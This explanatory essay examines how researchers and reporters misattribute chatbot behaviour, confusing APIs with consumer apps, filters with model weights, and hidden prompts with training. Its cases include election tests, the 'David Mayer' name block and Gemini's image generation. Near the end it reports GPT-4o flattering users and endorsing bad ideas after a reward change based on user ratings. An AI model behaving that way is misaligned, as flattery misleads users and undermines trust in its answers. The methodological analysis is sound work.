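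Three of the companies replied that users would see something else. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 is for developers, while the public uses the Meta AI assistant. He said Meta had given Meta AI the same prompts, and that most of its responses sent users to official sources. Google pointed out that the test had used its API through a third party, and Anthropic said its planned pop-up about voting information wouldn't appear in the API.

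Proof News had already listed the use of APIs as a limitation. It answered that many companies build apps on these APIs, so voters may encounter the models without knowing it. For example, Perplexity Labs and Poe offered chatbots that used Llama 2. This is a good reply to the "meaningless" criticism, but it doesn't support the headlines about popular chatbots. It also doesn't fully cover Perplexity Labs and Poe, which can add their own prompts and filters.

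Even as a test of the models, the study included some effects of settings. Output limits, which an app or another host might set higher, cut off some of the longer answers, and the organizers showed these to the raters unchanged. The limits may therefore have contributed to the 38% of answers that the raters judged incomplete.

Proof News also suggested that the companies might have installed "safety guardrails" on one subject, because all five models accurately answered a question about whether the 2020 election was stolen. If "guardrails" means filters, the evidence is weak, because two of the five models ran on Deep Infra's machines, outside their developers' own services, and all five could have learned the answer from widely available news reports.

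A month after publishing the results, Proof News tested four free chat products on six questions each. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta AI answered every question with a link to a page on USA.gov, a federal website, and that Gemini told users to try a Google search. These answers gave little information, but they weren't false. So by March 2024, the description of popular chatbots as sources of false voting information was wrong for Meta AI and Gemini, at least on these six questions. The description remains unproven for January, because the only evidence about any of the products at that time is Meta's account of its own test.

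The retest can't show why the other two companies' chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, gave better answers than their APIs had in January, including on the MAGA hat. The chatbots were running ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, while the January test had used GPT-4 and Claude 2. The model, the means of access and the date had all changed, and any of the three could explain the improvement. Proof News nevertheless presented the MAGA hat answers as the starkest contrast between the API and the chatbots.

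### A test of both routes

AI Forensics, a European research organization, made a stronger comparison later that year. It had helped the Dutch news program Nieuwsuur show that chatbots would write dishonest campaign strategies for the 2024 European elections. Google and Microsoft responded by restricting election questions, and Romano, Stanusch and colleagues then tested where the restrictions applied (*Chatbots*).

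| Date in 2024 | Route | Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Gemini on the web | 10 requests for campaign material, in English and Dutch | All |
| July 11 | Google's API, three Gemini models | The same 10 requests, in English | None |
| July 16 to 20 | Gemini on the web | 100 questions about elections, in five languages | 98 |

The two July tests used different prompts, so they don't form a paired comparison. The April test provides one, because Gemini on the web refused the same ten requests that the API later answered. Google could have relaxed its restrictions between April and July, but the web version's 98 refusals in July make that unlikely.

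Romano and colleagues' conclusion that Google put its election safeguards on the web version and not in the API is therefore well supported. On the web, Gemini also showed a standard disclaimer and ended the conversation, which is typical of a filter. The report doesn't identify the model behind the web version, so it could have different weights from the API model, but that is a much less plausible explanation.

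Gemini answered only two of the questions. Both asked in German for the latest election news and began with "Listen", a form of the German verb for "to list". Gemini replied with links to YouTube Music, including a pop song by Dua Lipa. The product may have processed the word as English, classified the request as one about audio and passed it to a music tool before the election filter could act.

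In the code of Microsoft Copilot's web page, the researchers found that ordinary answers appeared in one type of element and refusals in another, which was labeled as a disclaimer. The refusals always had the same text. A chat product's page code can therefore contain something close to an API's status field.

Copilot refused 90% of the questions about the European elections in English but only 28% in German. Because the refusals were stock messages in a separate page element, the difference more likely comes from a filter that worked poorly in German than from a model that had learned to be more cautious in English.

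The same report mistakenly contrasts Gemini's 98% with 50% for Copilot "on the same English prompts". The Gemini figure covers five languages and the Copilot figure covers ten. In English alone, Copilot refused 90% of the questions about the European elections and 96% of those about the American election, so most of the apparent gap comes from the other languages.

Gemini's restrictions also appeared in the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, a study of the 2024 British election, which found that Gemini often declined to answer. Proof News changed its method for *What's Up With ChatGPT?*, published around the American election that November, and put false rumors directly to five consumer products. States United's *AI and Elections* specifies its conditions even more closely, so readers can tell which product and which kind of user each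 result describes. The conditions include a free ChatGPT subscription, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI on an account with a history of reading election-skeptic material.

### Two answers from Claude

In another 2024 article, Proof News reported that when its reporter asked Claude through the API whether climate change is a hoax, Claude said it had no definitive view and that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides". In the chat product, Claude firmly rejected the idea.

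The article also tested an example from Anthropic's own prompt library, in which a journalist asks whether to accept a bribe from an official. The API first declined to advise. Anthropic updated the API before the reporter finished the article, and the new version advised against taking the bribe. The chat product also advised against it, but suggested offering the official a chance to resign quietly before publication.

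Proof News concluded that "the same AI model" had given three different answers, and attributed the differences to the additional safeguards that companies put on their own chatbots. The answers probably didn't all come from the same model, because one came after an update to the API. The safeguard explanation is also unproven. In its election tests, Proof News had used Claude 2 through the API and Claude 3 Sonnet in the chat product. If the climate test had the same mismatch, a newer model could explain the firmer answer without any safeguard.

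The observation is still useful, because a company that had built a news app on Claude's API would have received the evasive answer, whatever its cause. But the test can't show whether Anthropic had trained Claude to be evasive and then covered this up in its app, or had trained the evasiveness out of the next model.

Fallbacks have since made this kind of mistake easier, because checking the version once, at the start of a test, is no longer enough.

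### From a setting to the product

The study of political figures by Noels and colleagues has a less visible problem. They had replies from Gemini with the adjustable safety filters off. Because users of the Gemini app can't change those filters, the researchers sent all the prompts again through the API with the filters at their default level, and labeled these API replies "Gemini (UI)", for user interface.

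The label "Gemini (UI)" is inaccurate because the app was not tested. AI Forensics had found a few months earlier that Gemini on the web refused election requests that the API answered. The app might therefore have refused to discuss politicians much more often than "Gemini (UI)" did.

The two sets of Gemini replies also came from different models. The text describes the second set as a repeat with the filters turned on, but the paper's list of models gives Gemini Exp 1114 for the first and Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 for the second. Only two of the four possible combinations exist:

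| Model | Filters off | Default filters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Exp 1114 | "Gemini" | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 | Not tested | "Gemini (UI)" |

Let R be the refusal rate for a given model and filter setting. The difference between the two sets is

R(1.5 Pro, on) − R(Exp, off) = [R(1.5 Pro, on) − R(1.5 Pro, off)] + [R(1.5 Pro, off) − R(Exp, off)]

The first bracket is the effect of the filters on one model, and the second is the difference between the models with the filters off. Without a value for R(1.5 Pro, off), no one can separate the two effects.

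This affects the paper's conclusions to different degrees:

- *Default filters cause many of Gemini's refusals.* This survives, because many of the refusals are error messages that identify a safety block. The filter imposed those refusals whichever model was running. The size of the increase is uncertain, partly because an output filter reacts to what the model writes, and another version may write something different.
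- *"Gemini (UI)" refuses more often than any other Western model in the study.* This can stand as a statement about Google's API with default filters. As a statement about what people see in the Gemini app, it is unproven.
- *Models refuse most often about politicians from their own country or region.* The evidence from the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, and from DeepSeek and Qwen, doesn't involve Gemini. But the main American example is "Gemini (UI)", which refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many of the other models showed no clear preference of this kind. The American part of the pattern therefore depends largely on Google's API filters.
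- *Some models leave out facts more often than others.* The models that stand out here are Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT, so the label makes little difference.

No later test shows that the Gemini app behaved differently on these 2,371 names, so the claims about the app are unproven rather than false. Dai and colleagues took a similar risk with ChatGPT, but they called their result a simulation.

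### From a filter to the model

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, ChatGPT began to answer "Who is David Mayer?", stopped partway, deleted its text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." Users soon found that other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

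Some people looked for the cause in the model. In *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested *glitch tokens*, which are strings that make a model behave strangely because they are in its vocabulary but hardly appeared in its training. That explanation would place the problem in the model's weights and vocabulary.

Another reply in the same discussion gave good reasons to doubt that a glitch token was the cause. Glitch tokens had never produced this error message, and most systems would split "David Mayer" at the space into separate tokens, which the model would have seen many times in training.

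Comparing ChatGPT with other ways of using OpenAI's models showed that the glitch-token theory was wrong. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the names caused no problem in OpenAI's API or in its Playground, a website for testing models. Willison (2024) also noted that the problem affected only the consumer apps. Together with the deleted text, this points to an output filter in ChatGPT, and OpenAI later told The Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name".

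The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* correctly attributes the incident to hard-coded filters, but describes them as "likely related to post-training interventions". In AI research, *post-training* means the later stages of training, which change the model's weights. The editors may only have meant steps that a company takes after training, but a reader could easily conclude that training caused the behavior. An automated classification on the same page lists the case under "Lack of capability or robustness", although nothing suggests that the model was unable to write the name.

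When a reporter asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to say the name, it replied that it wasn't sure and could normally mention any name, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). One would expect this reply if a separate filter had deleted the text, because the model cannot observe the filter unless another part of the product adds a record of the block to its input.

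It is harder to tell why OpenAI chose these names than which layer blocked them. Ars Technica linked the filter to Hood, who had threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false claim that he had been in prison for bribery. It said the first of the name filters "possibly" dated from the April 2023 settlement of that dispute. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objected that this was speculation, and the Ars Technica author, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments that the filter had originated with the settlement. The explanation fits Hood and Turley, since ChatGPT had made up accusations about both. It fits Zittrain less well, since he said he hadn't asked OpenAI to exclude him. The name of Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI for defamation, caused no error.

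### When training and prompts are hard to separate

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. It also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. Many commentators concluded that Google had trained its model to hold a political view. Within days, Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people.

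The Gemini chatbot received the user's request and passed a description to Imagen 2, a separate model that made the picture. Users posted screenshots in which Gemini appeared to show that it had added words about ethnicity or gender to their requests. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told The Washington Post that Google might have been adding such terms behind the scenes, or might have generated many pictures and favored some when choosing which to display.

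In a blog post giving Google's account, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range made no sense. He added that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended. "Tuning" can mean changing a model's weights or adjusting the instructions around it, and the post didn't specify which.

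The layer responsible is therefore still in dispute. The rewritten requests are good evidence that added words played a part, though screenshots of a chatbot describing itself are not conclusive. Researchers could test this by sending the user's exact words directly to Imagen 2, and then the expanded version. If only the expanded version produced the strange pictures, Imagen 2's training would not be the main cause.

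If Gemini itself wrote the additional words, it could have been following a hidden instruction or a habit learned in training. Google could find out by running Gemini with and without the instruction and comparing the descriptions it writes. Outsiders couldn't do this without the hidden prompt.

Analyses can also make the reverse mistake and attribute trained behavior to a hidden prompt. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas. After a few days of complaints, OpenAI changed the system prompt and then withdrew the update. Users compared copies of the old and new prompts. The old one told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid flattery, so the old instruction seemed to be the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, encouraged this view when he wrote on X that the company had launched with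 a system message that had unintended effects.

In a longer review published on May 2, OpenAI attributed the flattery mainly to training. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. It also said that ChatGPT's memory could make the problem worse in some cases, so a product layer may have contributed.

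On this evidence, the system prompt was probably not the main cause of the flattery. Changing the prompt reduced it, but an instruction can suppress a behavior that comes from the weights, as xAI's prompt fix for Grok 4 did. The best test would have been to run the old and new weights with each of the two prompts. OpenAI could have published those four results but didn't, so the claim that training caused the flattery rests mostly on the company's own statement.

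### Developers' explanations as evidence

A developer knows which filters, prompts and weights were running, and outsiders usually don't, but the developer also has an interest in which of them gets blamed. A faulty prompt or filter sounds easy to fix, while a fault in training suggests that the company doesn't fully control its model. It can also be convenient for a developer to blame the way a researcher accessed the model, even when the objection is correct, as Meta's partly was.

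Companies also use words like "trained" loosely. In the March 2024 retest, Meta AI answered all the voting questions with a link to the same federal page. Roberts said afterward that it "is trained to direct people to authoritative information." Training could produce this behavior, but so could a hidden instruction or a rule that recognizes election questions, and his wording doesn't establish which one Meta used.

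Explanations may also change within days. OpenAI first said about "David Mayer" that ChatGPT might withhold some information to protect people's privacy, then later called the block a mistake. Both statements could be true if a privacy tool flagged the wrong name, but someone who read only the first would have thought the block was intentional.

A company's explanation deserves more weight if it goes against the company's interest or if others can check it. In its review of GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted, against its own interest, that it had released the update although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Google said that it restricted election questions in Gemini, which anyone could check by asking the app one. Anthropic attributed the missing voting links in Claude to "a couple of bugs" in the rollout. That explanation is plausible, and if true, the missing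 links were no evidence about Claude's training, but it didn't go against Anthropic's interest and outsiders couldn't confirm it.

### A cheap check for each fault

Most of these problems would have come to light in a short additional test.

| Fault | Example | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an API result the behavior of a chatbot | Coverage of the January 2024 election test | Type a few of the same questions into each chat product on the same day |
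| Comparing two routes that run different models | Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet | Record the model name on both routes before the first question, and with every reply if a fallback is possible |
| Naming a setting after a product | "Gemini (UI)" | Ask the app about a few dozen of the same people |
| Changing the model and the filter together | The two sets of Gemini replies | Run one version with the filters on and off |
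| Blaming the model for a filter's block | "David Mayer" | Ask for the same words through the API |
| Blaming an image model for words added to the request | Gemini's pictures of people | Send the user's exact words directly to the image model |
| Taking a successful prompt fix as proof of the cause | GPT-4o's flattery | Run the old and new weights with the same prompt |

Outsiders can run the first five checks while the models are still available. The image check depends on whether the developer offers the image model separately, and the last check requires access to both versions of the weights.

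A few questions are enough to detect a large difference. If an app refuses 98% of election questions, as Gemini did in July 2024, it will refuse all five questions in a test about nine times in ten. Five questions are a poor test for rare behavior, though. If an app gives a false answer to one question in ten, five questions will miss the problem 59% of the time, so five good answers don't show that the app is accurate.
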